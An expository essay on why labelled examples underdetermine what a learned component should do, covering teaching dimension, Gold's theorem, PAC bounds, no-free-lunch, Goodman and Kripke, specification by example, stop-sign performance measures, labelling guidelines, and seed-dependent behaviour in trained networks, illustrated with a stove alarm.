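A camera with sixteen pixels, each black or white, can produce 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different images. A yes-or-no function gives one answer for each image, so there are 2^65,536 such functions, a number with 19,729 digits. Suppose the hypothesis class contains all of them, and the developers label 10,000 distinct images, about 15 per cent of the total. Each label fixes the answer for only one image. The answer for each of the remaining 55,536 images can still be yes or no, so the version space contains 2^55,536 functions.

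For any unlabelled image, exactly half of the functions that fit the labels return "yes", because each of them can be paired with one that differs only in returning "no" for that image. A majority vote among the functions that fit would therefore end in a tie, even for an image that differs by one pixel from a labelled one. After 65,535 labels, two functions would still fit, and they would return different answers for the last image. A wrong label would also go unnoticed, because some function in the class fits any set of labels.

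Larger cameras make the shortage of examples much worse, since 400 black-or-white pixels allow about 10¹²⁰ possible images. The sixteen-pixel class is an extreme case, because practical learning methods do not treat all functions alike. It shows that the examples by themselves determine only the answers to the labelled inputs. In the temperature case, the examples could determine the answers for other readings only because the class had excluded every rule that wasn't a threshold.

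### Examples chosen by someone who knows the answer

Readings 59 and 60 were good examples because somebody picked them. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defines a measure of how few examples are enough when they are picked well. Each function in a class has a smallest number of labelled examples that can leave it as the only function in the version space. Other researchers had named this number the function's "specification number". The teaching dimension of the class is the largest of these numbers. The examples must work for every learner that stays consistent with them, which rules out private codes, such as agreeing that a picture of a kettle means rule 17.

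| Class | Teaching dimension | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds in whole degrees | 2 | The readings on either side of the threshold |
| Boxes on a grid in d dimensions | 2 + 2d | Two opposite corners of the box and 2d points just outside it |
| All functions on 16-pixel images | 65,536 | Every image |

*A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares the two chosen examples for a threshold with n random ones, which reduce the error only about as fast as 1/n. A box is a rule with a lower and an upper limit on each of several quantities. For example, an alarm uses a two-dimensional box if it reacts when the temperature and the time since anyone touched the stove are both within set ranges. Two opposite corners, labelled "yes", show the least that the box must cover. An example one step outwards from each corner in each dimension, labelled "no",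 shows that the box extends no further. A box in two dimensions therefore needs six examples, and a box in ten dimensions needs only 22. Identifying one of the unrestricted functions takes a label for every image, because leaving out any one image leaves two functions that fit the examples.

Goldman and Kearns also describe a class that looks easy but is very hard to teach. For example, a car might have to learn one of 1,001 braking rules for a thousand types of object. One rule brakes for everything, and each of the others makes an exception for a single type. A rule with an exception can be taught with one example, the exception itself. Teaching the rule without exceptions takes a thousand examples, because each "brake" label excludes only one other rule. After seeing 999 types labelled "brake", the car may still have a rule that doesn't brake for the last type.

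The small numbers in the table depend on a teacher who already knows the rule. Anyone who picks 59 and 60 knows that the limit is 60 and could have written it down. The makers of the stove alarm could heat a pan slowly and ask people when they would start to worry. This would give them two adjacent readings for that pan in that kitchen, but they would have to repeat it for every other combination of pan, contents and bystanders.

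The learner also has to stay within the class, and examples cannot always ensure that. Goldman and Kearns show this for rules made up of alternatives, such as "smoke, or a hot ring with nobody in the room". Examples can force the learner to add an alternative, but they cannot limit how many it adds, so someone has to state that limit separately.

### Recordings of danger only

The makers might collect only positive examples, which are recordings of dangerous heat. With the temperature rules, a "yes" at 60 and another at 100 leave every threshold from 1 to 60 possible. The lowest would set off the alarm for a pan at room temperature, and it would still fit every further positive example, because positive examples exclude only rules that react too rarely. The makers need negative examples to exclude rules that react too often.

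*Language Identification in the Limit* (E. Mark Gold, 1967) models how a learner could identify a language from examples. Gold had in mind children, who hear many correct sentences but seldom learn which sentences are wrong. In his model a language is a set of strings, so the set of inputs to which an alarm should react would also count as a language. A teacher presents members of the set one at a time, in any order, and must eventually present every member. The learner guesses the set after each example and succeeds if, from some point on, the guess is correct and never changes, though nobody tells the learner when that point has come.

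A learner can learn some classes from positive examples alone. Shafer (2021) explains in the lecture notes *Language Identification in the Limit*, which share Gold's title, that the class of all finite sets is one of them. The learner guesses exactly the items seen so far, and this guess is right once every item in the set has appeared. The temperature thresholds are also learnable if the learner always guesses the lowest reading that has had a "yes". Until a reading of 60 appears, an alarm built on this guess will miss some dangerous pans.

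If the class contains all finite sets and a single infinite one, every learner fails. Shafer's proof starts from a learner that can identify the infinite set. After some finite run of examples, this learner must guess the infinite set, and no further member of that set can change its guess. But the examples in this run form a finite set, which is also in the class. If that finite set is the right answer, the teacher can repeat its members forever, and the learner will keep guessing the infinite set, an overgeneralisation that no positive example can correct.

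Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, explains that the theorem's proof covers every learner, whatever its strategy or memory, although it is commonly believed to concern only learners without biases. He adds that a class is hard to learn because of how its sets are nested within one another, not because of how complicated each set is. Infinitely many sets that share no members are easy to tell apart, because one example identifies the set.

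With negative examples as well as positive ones, the learner can eventually reach a correct rule by going through a list of all the rules in the class and always guessing the first one that fits every example so far. Each wrong rule higher up the list gives the wrong answer for some input, and the learner discards it when that input appears with its label. According to Gold's abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, both kinds of example together make all context-sensitive languages learnable. Positive examples alone are not enough even for the regular languages, a much simpler class.

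*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proved a similar contrast for programs that check whether a text-generating model makes false statements. If the checker learns only from correct statements, its task is exactly as hard as Gold's. If it also gets statements labelled as incorrect, it can succeed for any class that can be written out as a list. One of the paper's examples appears to be wrong. It presents the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on as a class that can't be learned from positive examples, but a learner can guess the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far. Once the smallest number in the set has appeared, that guess is correct and never changes.

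All these learners succeed only eventually, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples it takes. Johnson shows that if a learner must succeed within n examples, no learner can always tell two overlapping sets apart, because the first n examples may all come from the overlap. Including negative examples doesn't remove this problem, since two rules can agree on the first n inputs and differ on the next. However many of the 10,000 sixteen-pixel images were negative examples, 2^55,536 functions would still fit all 10,000.

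Johnson doubts that the theorem reveals much about children, because it requires learners to succeed even on bizarre sequences of sentences that no child would hear. The same doubt applies to recordings from ordinary kitchens. But even ordinary recordings of dangerous pans can't rule out an alarm that goes off too often, because none of them shows that the alarm should stay silent for a harmless pan.

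Researchers have since looked for easier versions of Gold's task, and *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) surveys this work. In one version, the learner submits a short list of candidates and succeeds if the right one is on it. In another, the learner receives a trace of the steps by which a machine accepted each example. These traces let learners identify languages in classes where they fail in Gold's version, but people who label a kitchen scene as dangerous can rarely supply such a trace.

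### What a random sample promises

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a criterion that does not demand exactness. The learner only has to be probably approximately correct, or PAC. The examples are independent random draws from some source, and the inputs met later come from the same source. The learner may choose any function in the version space. The number ε is the share of later inputs on which this function may be wrong, and δ is the probability of drawing such an unlucky sample that the function is wrong more often than that. If the class H is finite and contains the right function, this many examples are enough:

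m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

The lecture slides *Computational Learning Theory* credit the theorem to David Haussler (1988). A function that is wrong on at least a share ε of inputs agrees with one random example with probability at most 1 − ε. It agrees with m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). The class contains at most |H| such functions, so the probability that any of them agrees with all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the bound.

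Suppose the developers accept 5 per cent errors and want 99 per cent confidence in their sample, so that ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. For the 300 temperature thresholds, ln|H| is 5.70 and the bound is 207 examples. A continuous scale has infinitely many thresholds, so the formula no longer applies, but Farchi (2017) argues in *ML concepts and pitfalls* that the sample only needs to contain a reading close to the threshold on each side. His calculation gives 212 examples.

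The bound grows only with the logarithm of the class's size, so it can stay small even for large classes. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* considers rules that require some of 30 yes-or-no features to be present and others to be absent. There are about 206 trillion such rules and more than a billion possible inputs, but 752 examples are enough for the same ε and δ.

For the class of all functions on sixteen-pixel images, the natural logarithm of the number of functions is 45,426. The bound therefore requires 908,614 examples, almost fourteen times the number of possible images. With 10,000 examples, solving the formula for ε gives 4.5. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound then guarantees nothing about the learner's accuracy.

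The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, but fewer may be enough. A network with a million 32-bit parameters can produce up to 2^32,000,000 functions, for which the bound is about 440 million examples. Developers often get low error rates on held-out data with far fewer. Training such networks must therefore favour functions that happen to suit the data, but counting the functions does not show which ones it favours.

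When the guarantee does hold, it limits the proportion of errors but not where they fall. If one kitchen recording in a thousand shows a fire, an alarm that misses every fire is wrong on only 0.1 per cent of recordings. For the class of 1,001 braking rules with at most one exception, the bound requires 231 random examples, but ruling out every exception takes a thousand well-chosen ones. A car that never brakes for one uncommon type of object can easily have an error rate below 5 per cent.

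The promise also fails under a distribution shift, a systematic difference between the inputs met in use and those used for training and testing. If the recordings come from homes where every pan was either below 40°C or above 90°C, a threshold of 90°C makes no mistakes on them, however many we collect. But in a canteen that keeps its pans at 60 to 80°C, an alarm with that threshold never reacts, though by the 60°C rule it should react to every pan.

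Farchi, a researcher at IBM, warns that people implicitly assume a component will meet the same distribution of inputs in use as in training, and says testers have to test this assumption too. In Zave and Jackson's terms, it is a domain assumption. A brake tester can state the corresponding assumption as a coefficient of friction, but the makers of the stove alarm would have to describe how often every kind of kitchen scene occurs.

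### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a training method that needs fewer examples for every task. In Farchi's version, an opponent chooses the correct function by tossing a coin for every possible input, and the learner then sees the labels for at most half of the inputs. Any answer the learner gives for an unseen input has an even chance of being wrong. At least half the inputs are unseen, so the learner's expected error is at least one quarter. Since this is an average over all functions, the learner's error must be at least that high on at least one of them.

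For the sixteen-pixel camera with 10,000 labelled images, 85 per cent of possible images are unseen and the average error is 42 per cent. The average error is the same for a sophisticated neural network and for a program that stores the labelled images and outputs "no" for all others.

A method can do better than guessing on some tasks only if it does worse than guessing on others. Suppose a program gives each new image the label of the most similar image it has seen. It will do well if similar images usually have the same label. It will do very badly if the label depends on whether the number of black pixels is odd or even, because switching one pixel between black and white always changes the label.

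Learning can still work despite the theorem, because whether a pan is dangerous isn't random. But developers can infer little about any real task from the average over all functions, so they need a reason to think that their method suits the task. Tests on held-back recordings can provide one for inputs from the same source.

### Grue and quus

Philosophers have reached related conclusions without counting functions. Nelson Goodman did so in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented colour word, "grue". If we take the end of 2030 as the cutoff date, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before then, or if it is blue and nobody does.

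1. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green.
2. All those examinations took place before the end of 2030, so every one of those emeralds is also grue.
3. If many positive instances and no counterexamples are enough to support a generalisation, the emeralds support "all emeralds are grue" as well as they support "all emeralds are green".
4. An emerald that nobody examines until 2031 is grue only if it is blue.
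5. The same observations therefore give equal support to the prediction that this emerald will be green and to the prediction that it will be blue.

Goodman expected later emeralds to be green, but he concluded that positive instances alone cannot be what makes that prediction reasonable. He argued that "grue" seems artificial only to people who start with "green" and "blue" and so need a date to define it. He added the word "bleen", for blue things examined before the date and green things not examined before it. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so "green" would seem artificial to them. His solution was that "green" has a better record because people have used it in so many earlier predictions, which is a fact about the word's history that no list of emeralds contains.

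In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke defines "quus" as an operation that gives the same result as "plus" if both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. A person who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic replies that the person has always meant quus by the word "plus", and so should have answered 5.

1. Every sum that the person has ever done fits both plus and quus.
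2. If 125 is correct given what the person meant, some fact about the person must make it true that they meant plus.
3. Their past answers cannot be that fact, because they fit both operations.
4. An instruction they once learned, such as "count the two heaps together", cannot be it either, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.
5. Their tendency to answer 125 cannot be it, because people also tend to make certain mistakes, and what someone would answer does not settle what they should answer.
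6. No feeling or mental picture that accompanies adding contains the answers to sums the person has never considered.
7. No fact about the person therefore makes 125 correct and 5 wrong.

Many philosophers reject this conclusion, often by disputing the claim about tendencies. They argue that what a person would answer under suitable conditions, with enough time and attention, could settle what they meant. Kripke reads Wittgenstein as offering a different solution, in which people call an answer correct when it agrees with what others in their community would say.

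The two arguments raise different problems for the stove alarm. Goodman's is about which rule the labels support. "React to dangerous heat" fits all the recordings, and so does "react to dangerous heat before the release date and to harmless heat afterwards". Kripke's is about what makes an answer wrong. Suppose the alarm reacts to a fondue pot, and nobody has labelled anything like one. The developers call this a false alarm, but no existing label makes it one. If asked, the labellers will probably agree with one another, but their agreement is a new judgement about fondue pots.

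Kripke's argument also applies to written rules, since a sceptic could reinterpret the words "60 degrees and above". In practice, though, two engineers with thermometers will apply those words the same way to almost any pan. The written rule is better than the recordings because people agree more reliably about how to apply it to new cases.

### Biases that people and programs share

One reply is that nobody learns by considering every possible function. People expect emeralds to keep their colour and a pan that is two degrees hotter to be about equally dangerous. Learning programs also favour some functions over others. Many image networks apply the same pattern detectors at every position in the picture, so they tend to respond similarly to a pan on the left of the stove and one on the right. Favouring some of the functions that fit the examples over others is called a bias, a term that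 does not imply unfairness here. If the program's biases resemble those of the people who labelled the recordings, a modest number of examples may be enough for the alarm to react as those people would.

By the no-free-lunch theorem, any program that succeeds on unseen inputs must have an inductive bias that suits its task. When a network does well on recordings that its developers kept out of training, this is good evidence that its bias suits similar recordings.

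The temperature alarm allows a rough comparison of how much the bias and the examples each narrow the choice of function. Its thermometer has 301 possible readings, so there are 2³⁰¹ possible yes-or-no functions. The sentence "react at some temperature from 1 to 300 and above" leaves 300 of them, which is equivalent to halving the number almost 293 times. The two examples at 59 and 60 reduce those 300 to one, which is equivalent to about eight more halvings. An engineer wrote the sentence, so a colleague can read it and object, for instance, that a very low reading may mean a broken sensor and should set off the alarm too.

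For an image network, nobody has written down how to choose among the rules that fit the examples. The choice depends on the network's layout, the training algorithm, the random starting values and the order of the examples. Developers usually select these for the error rates they produce, and seldom because someone has decided how the alarm should treat unfamiliar pans. An instruction to prefer the simplest rule would not settle the choice, because which rule is simplest depends on the vocabulary used to state it, as Goodman's colour words show.

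People's shared biases also don't settle every case. People may disagree, for instance, about how worrying a covered pot is when the cook has left the room. Developers can ask for more labels in such cases, particularly where candidate rules give different answers, but they have to find the cases first.

Suppose two networks fit every recording but give different outputs for a pan of burning sugar under a glass lid. Networks trained on the same data have differed similarly in experiments. The outputs differ because the networks have different inductive biases, both compatible with everything the developers supplied. To reject one network, a tester needs a judgement about burning sugar under a lid that is in neither the recordings nor any written requirement.

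## Whether the examples can serve as the specification

Developers without a written specification still have their labelled recordings, and several researchers have proposed treating such data as the specification. One way to test this proposal is to ask whether anyone could use the data, before the component exists, to establish that a certain behaviour would be wrong. The A320's clause about shock absorbers passes this test, because an engineer who has read it knows that a controller is faulty if it unlocks the reversers with only one shock absorber compressed. For a learned component, the test has to be applied both to the number of mistakes it makes and to its individual outputs. A client may be able to reject a detector for making too many mistakes but still be unable to show that its output for an unlabelled picture is a mistake.

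### The data set as a statement of the goal

In his essay *Software 2.0* (2017), Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, describes training as a kind of compilation in which the data set and the layout of a neural network take the place of source code. In ordinary programming, a person writes instructions, and a compiler translates them into a form that a machine can run. In Karpathy's account, the programmer states a goal, such as matching a set of input-output pairs, and chooses the network's layout, which limits the programs that training can reach. The training algorithm then searches among these for a program that achieves the goal. The people who label examples become the programmers, and when the network fails on a rare case, they add labelled examples of that case instead of editing instructions.

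Calling the data set source code is a good description of how developers work, but engineers normally judge source code against a separate specification, which is still missing here. If the data set is instead treated as the goal, every network that matches it has succeeded, even one with a grue-like rule that changes on the release date.

Karpathy's own essay suggests that something other than the data ultimately determines which labels are correct. He imagines tools that flag images whose labels look mistaken. A label can be mistaken only by a standard outside the data set, and for kitchen scenes that standard is a person's judgement.

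He also warns that networks can fail silently by adopting biases from data sets too large for people to examine. In a later statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Karpathy says the best predictor of whether training will work for a task is whether people can verify the results. Verification requires, among other things, an automatic way to score each attempt. A computer can score a game of Go from the rules, but it can score the stove alarm only against labels that people supply.

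### What a training set leaves out

Salay and Czarnecki deny that a training set is an adequate substitute for a specification. They argue that a specification is valuable for safety because it covers a potentially infinite set of cases. A training set is necessarily incomplete, and nothing guarantees that it is representative. Even a representative set may contain too few dangerous situations, because these are rare.

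The objection applies when some possible inputs have no label and nobody has stated how to work out their outputs from the labelled cases. It doesn't affect the staircase lamp, because its four rows cover every case.

Salay and Czarnecki also explain why training doesn't count as verification. The algorithm adjusts the network until it matches the training set, so the network is "correct by construction" with respect to that set, as far as the network and the algorithm allow. Checking it against the same examples again adds little, so recordings held back from training are better evidence.

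People can find some faults without any specification. Salay and Czarnecki note that someone who reads the logic of a pedestrian detector could spot a bad rule, because everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians. However, this works only after the detector has been built, and only if people can read its logic.

### Specification by example in ordinary software

Programmers have used examples as specifications for decades. In a practice called specification by example, customers, programmers and testers agree on concrete cases before anyone writes the code, and the cases become automatic tests. For a shop, they might agree that a customer pays for delivery on an order of €49.99 but not on one of €50. LeSS's *Specification by Example*, a guide to using the practice on large software projects, cites a claim by Melnik and Martin that tests and requirements become indistinguishable as they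 become more formal.

The blog post *Are Tests really Specifications?* (2006) disputes this, using the example of raising a number to a power. A programmer may list correct results such as 2⁴ = 16 and (−2)³ = −8, but the list doesn't define the operation. Two equations do, at least for whole-number powers from zero upwards:

a⁰ = 1 and aⁿ = a × aⁿ⁻¹

Suppose a program ignores the sign of a, multiplies as usual, and puts the sign back at the end. It gets both listed results right, but for (−2)⁴ it returns −16, whereas the equations give −2 × (−8) = 16. Someone who has only the two examples, and not the equations, can't show that the program is wrong. Adding (−2)⁴ = 16 as a third example would exclude this program but not every other wrong one.

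In Artima's interview *Contract-Driven Development*, Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, says he regards tests as a way to find errors. He expects programmers who avoid stating anything in general terms to get into trouble.

Specification by example still works in practice, because people supply the missing rule. A programmer infers a threshold of €50 from the two orders and can ask whether it applies before or after a discount. *The Problem With Example-Based Testing Isn't the Examples*, a developer's blog post, describes reading the tests for a warehouse program and finding general rules that the team had never written in a design document. One was that nobody can take out more items than they put in.

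Martin Fowler, the software author who named the practice, made clear that it depends on people in a 2004 text that a Chinese site reposted as *TDD的核心*. He wrote that it works only if both sides collaborate, that the examples prompt the designers to form abstractions, and that it is never his only tool.

When developers train a component, an algorithm replaces the programmer. It selects a function that fits the examples, without a conversation in which someone might notice that the customer meant something else.

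The examples are also less binding for a learned component than for a conventional program. If the shop's program charges for delivery on a €50 order, the testers have found a bug, but the developers of a pedestrian detector expect it to get some labelled pictures wrong and may release it anyway.

### Fit instead of correctness

This tolerance for mistakes is central to Kästner's account of learned components in *Machine Learning in Production* (2025). A program that calculates tomorrow's date has a bug if it gets a single date wrong, but a cancer detector that is right about 90 per cent of its test images might be pretty good. Kästner therefore recommends asking whether a trained model fits its purpose rather than whether it is correct. He argues that without a specification, developers can't verify a model, only validate it.

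He compares machine learning to requirements engineering. A requirements engineer interviews people and works out rules that suit them, while a training algorithm finds rules that fit the data. On this view, the trained model can count as the specification, and turning it into a running program is routine.

If the trained model is the specification, it exists only after training, so nobody can use it beforehand to reject anything. Afterwards, every faithful copy of the model meets it. A stove alarm that ignores burning sugar under a lid would be working as specified, and its makers would have to ask whether that specification suits the people in the kitchen. Investigators could judge whether the A320's clause was suitable by reading it, but Kästner acknowledges that most models are hard to interpret, which makes them harder to validate than written requirements.

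Developers therefore rely on more examples, which must come from the places where people will use the model. Kästner warns that a cancer detector developed with one hospital's scanners and patients may be much less accurate at another.

He also cautions against idealising ordinary software. It rarely has a comprehensive formal specification either, and engineers have long built safe systems from unreliable parts. But the researchers who tested the Danfoss refrigeration controller knew which figures its documents lacked, whereas the developers of a learned component may not know what is missing.

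### Test data agreed in advance

In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, engineers at the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO, propose restoring some of the usual order of work by treating the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. Developers commonly split one body of data into the two sets, so the sets resemble each other, but nobody has established how either relates to the conditions in which the component will operate on the road. Kuwajima and colleagues want the developer and the client to agree on what the test data must contain before anyone collects them.

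In their example, a component has to distinguish pedestrians from vehicles. Fine days make up 40 per cent of the test data, fine nights 30, rainy days 20 and rainy nights 10. Each condition can have its own required recognition rates. On fine days, the component must recognise 90 per cent of pedestrians and 80 per cent of vehicles. The pedestrian rate is higher because many people are out walking and the client gives them priority. On fine nights, the component must recognise 85 per cent of each.

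A client can write these figures down before training starts and later reject a component that recognises only 80 per cent of pedestrians on fine nights. The shares also record an assumption about the domain. Operators of a car in a city where half of all nights are rainy can see that this assumption is false there.

However, these rates limit only how many pedestrians the component misses. It could stay within the limits and still miss everyone who uses a wheelchair, because few pedestrians do. The client could add wheelchairs as a separate condition, but somebody has to think of it, and the number of combinations of conditions grows quickly. Kuwajima and colleagues mention CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of 1,469 risks for computer vision, which form more than a million pairs.

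The training data are harder to accept as a design specification. Engineers expect to be able to rebuild the same product from its design, and training data alone don't allow this. Kuwajima and colleagues say that to reproduce a model, developers must also record its structure, the starting values, the learning rate and the random number seeds, so they call the training data an indirect part of the design specification.

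### Stop signs for training and for driving

Berry uses the example of a component that should return only images containing stop signs. This requirement states what people want but doesn't help anyone identify those images, so developers evaluate such components with measurements. Berry proposes that the specification consist of these measures, the values that people will accept, and the information about the context of use that they need to judge those values. It would also include any data the component needs to work, such as its training data.

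Berry uses three measures. Recall is the share of all correct answers that the component returns. Precision is the share of returned answers that are correct. Summarization, as he uses the term, is the share of the input that the component filters out so that people don't have to look at it.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 images contain a stop sign. The component returns 400 images, and 190 of these do contain one. The measures are then:

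- recall = 190/200 = 95%
- precision = 190/400 = 47.5%
- summarization = 1 − 400/1,000 = 60%

Berry imagines two uses for such a component. In the first, people want pictures of stop signs for training another system. The component returns 400 of 1,000 images, and people discard the 210 without a stop sign. At three seconds per image, checking the 400 takes 20 minutes, compared with 50 minutes for all 1,000. In the second, the component is in a self-driving car, and nobody has time to check an image before the car brakes.

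| Result | Preparing training pictures | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| 190 signs found | The pictures go into the training set | The car stops as it should |
| 10 signs missed | The training set lacks ten pictures | The car may drive past the sign |
| 210 false reports | People discard them | The car stops for no reason, and the car behind may hit it |

The component, the labelled images and the measurements are the same in both columns. If the labelled images were the whole specification, both uses would have the same specification, and the component would have to be acceptable for both or for neither. Berry avoids this by including the context in the specification.

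He suggests setting the acceptable values by comparing the component with people. Experts label a reference collection, and their average individual scores against it give the recall and precision people can achieve. The driving component must reach both figures. The component that prepares training pictures must reach the human recall, and checking its output must take less time than searching all the images by hand.

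Berry guesses that people achieve about 99 per cent on both measures, and notes that someone should test this. If he is right, the component in his example fails for both uses, because it would have to find 198 of the 200 signs and it found only 190. Looking through the 400 returned images can't recover the ten it missed. Its recall of 95 per cent is good enough for preparing training pictures only if people searching by hand would do no better. That is possible when they have to look through 1,000 images, and Berry calls the figures "not bad" with this condition in mind.

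Precision also depends on how common stop signs are. The component wrongly reported a sign in 210 of the 800 images without one, or about 26 per cent. If only 20 of every 1,000 scenes on a drive contained a stop sign, then at the same rates the component would find 19 of the 20 and make about 257 false reports, so its precision would be roughly 7 per cent.

One of the four data scientists interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Vogelsang and Borg, 2019) said most people don't understand this dependence. He often prefers a measure called lift, which compares a model with random selection. If 15 per cent of a population belong to the group a client is looking for, a model with a precision of 60 per cent has a lift of 4.

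In Zave and Jackson's formula, Berry's requirement R is to return only images with stop signs, and to do so as well as a human would. S consists of the measures and their acceptable values. D contains the facts needed to get from S to R, including that the training data are true and representative of the world.

People can write such a specification before building the component and use it to reject one that performs badly. But Berry concedes that the decision won't always be a simple yes or no. For example, it is unclear what to do if a component just misses one threshold and beats all the others. Developers also can't promise in advance to reach a threshold because, according to a survey that Vogelsang and Borg cite, developers can't estimate beforehand how accurate a component will be. Brake engineers, by contrast, can work out from the available grip whether a stopping distance is possible.

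Berry's specification, "as well as a human would," also doesn't determine the right output for a new picture until a human has looked at it.

### Instructions for the people who label

Developers often give labellers instructions, which are the closest thing many learned components have to a written specification. The makers of the stove alarm might write, "Label a pot as dangerous if the ring under it is on and nobody has been in the room for ten minutes." This instruction also covers recordings that nobody has made yet. Two people can use it to agree, before training begins, that the alarm should go off for such a pot.

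Without such a rule, labellers may give different answers. Suppose two people label the same 1,000 recordings and disagree about 60 of them. The alarm must contradict one of them on each of the 60, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 97 per cent. An instruction that settles the 60 cases can raise that limit, but more training can't.

Kognic's *Creating Effective Data Labeling Guidelines for Autonomous Vehicles* describes how the annotation company writes these instructions. Its staff review the intended use with the client, remove ambiguities and identify the errors that would matter most. Staff and client exchange questions until they agree on what a correct annotation is. The company then trains its annotators on the guideline, because people interpret even an agreed text differently.

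Kognic sells this service and has reason to present it as orderly. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), which analyses interviews in the Swedish car industry, reports instead that carmakers and their suppliers had widespread difficulty specifying the data and annotations they needed. They lacked effective measures of data quality and a clear definition of annotation quality, and their working methods were ambiguous.

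*RE for AI in Practice* (2025) traces how flaws in annotation requirements carry through the development of perception systems for cars. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) classifies annotation errors. Practitioners who reviewed the classification found it useful for tracing the causes of errors and improving guidelines, and compared it to the lists of possible failures that engineers draw up for other products.

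Labelling instructions also don't determine which recordings to collect. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that developers often leave their assumptions about where a component will be used implicit in their choice of training data. It proposes deriving data requirements from a model of what causes what, and applies this to a detector for cooling faults in electric motors. A motor can run hot because its cooling has failed or because it is working hard. If the recordings don't include hard-working motors with good cooling, the trained detector may report a fault in every such motor.

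The instruction about the pot has two further gaps as a specification. Like "hotter than 60°C", it describes the kitchen, not the camera's pixels, so it is closer to a requirement. It also doesn't state how many mistakes are acceptable. Developers can fill the second gap with Berry's measures and Kuwajima's list of conditions. They can then reject a component for its error rate and identify many individual outputs as wrong.

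The instructions usually improve as the work goes on, because a labeller who doesn't know how to label a recording can ask, and the answer can become a new rule. This restores some of the conversation that makes specification by example work. But labellers ask only about recordings they have been given. If none of these shows burning sugar under a glass lid, the question of how to label it may never come up, and the instructions would then have no rule for it.

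## Components that fit the same examples and then behave differently

Networks that fit the same examples can still differ on other inputs, such as the pan of burning sugar under a glass lid. Researchers have measured how much such networks differ by training the same design many times. Others have examined components that learned an unintended rule because it fitted the examples as well as the intended one. Two cases from public roads, a fatal crash in Arizona and driverless taxis passing stopped school buses, are harder to interpret because rules written by engineers also affected how the cars behaved.

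### Fifty networks and fifty random seeds

A single number, the random seed, determines a network's random starting values and the order of its training examples. Developers seldom care which seed they use, since any seed normally leads to about the same test score.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, checked whether the seed affects anything that the test score doesn't measure. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. On photographs kept out of training, the copies got 75.9 per cent right on average. The standard deviation, which measures how far the copies typically were from that average, was about 0.1 percentage points.

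The researchers then gave the copies heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs. The average score fell to 19.7 per cent, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times what it was on the ordinary photographs. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about half a point apart on the ordinary photographs and about eleven points apart on the pixelated ones. Picking the copy with the best ordinary score wouldn't have helped to find one that did well on the pixelated photographs, because the researchers found no reliable link between the two scores.

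The average score may have fallen because pixelation removes information that any classifier needs. That can't explain why the copies differ from one another, since they all received the same pictures. Their training examples didn't specify how to classify pixelated photographs, so the seed determined how each copy did so. For instance, the examples may have allowed a copy to recognize dogs by either the texture of their fur or their outline. Both methods work on sharp photographs, but pixelation destroys texture sooner than outline. We can't tell from the scores alone which features any copy used.

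Even on the ordinary photographs, two copies gave different answers for 16 per cent of the pictures on average. They made about the same number of mistakes, but on different pictures. Both copies would still meet an acceptance criterion of 75 per cent accuracy. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions, they disagreed on 51 per cent of the pictures.

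D'Amour and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a medical network that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They made ten copies that differed only in the random settings at the start of the last stage of training. The training pictures came from four types of camera, and they tested the copies on pictures from a fifth. They measured accuracy as the probability that a copy gives a diseased eye a higher score than a healthy one. This probability varied more between copies on pictures from the fifth type of camera than on the standard test set.

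The test set had only 287 pictures from the new camera, against 3,712 in the standard set, and smaller sets produce more variation by chance. The researchers allowed for this and calculated that chance alone would produce such a difference less than 1 per cent of the time. They also compared how well the copies' stated probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease. On this measure, two copies were nearly identical for all four familiar cameras but clearly different for the fifth. A clinic with that camera could therefore refer different patients to a specialist depending on an arbitrary seed. The training pictures had not separated signs of disease in the retina from signs of disease as these four cameras show them.

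A third experiment, on a network that classifies skin conditions, gave weaker results. The researchers checked whether the accuracy of ten copies of the network varied unusually on each of four skin types. It did on only one, where variation that large would arise by chance 3 per cent of the time. In four such checks, at least one result that strong would arise by chance about one time in nine. The researchers call these results exploratory.

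### Shoulders in chest X-rays

Retraining with new seeds exposes an open question only if different seeds lead to different answers. If the training method always produces the same unwanted rule, all the copies give the same answers and comparing them doesn't reveal the problem.

This can happen when something irrelevant in the pictures correlates with the label. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer detector that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. During the Covid-19 pandemic, developers trained classifiers on public chest X-ray collections that had a similar flaw. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes one such project, in which researchers used software to highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the network's output. Doctors who saw the results wondered why the software had highlighted the shoulders.

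In children, the bones near the shoulder are still growing, and their growth zones close by adulthood. The researchers went back to the data and found that every X-ray labelled "normal" or "viral pneumonia" came from a child, while most of the Covid-19 X-rays came from older adults. The examples had therefore barely separated two rules:

- report Covid-19 if the lungs show signs of it
- report Covid-19 if the bones are those of an adult

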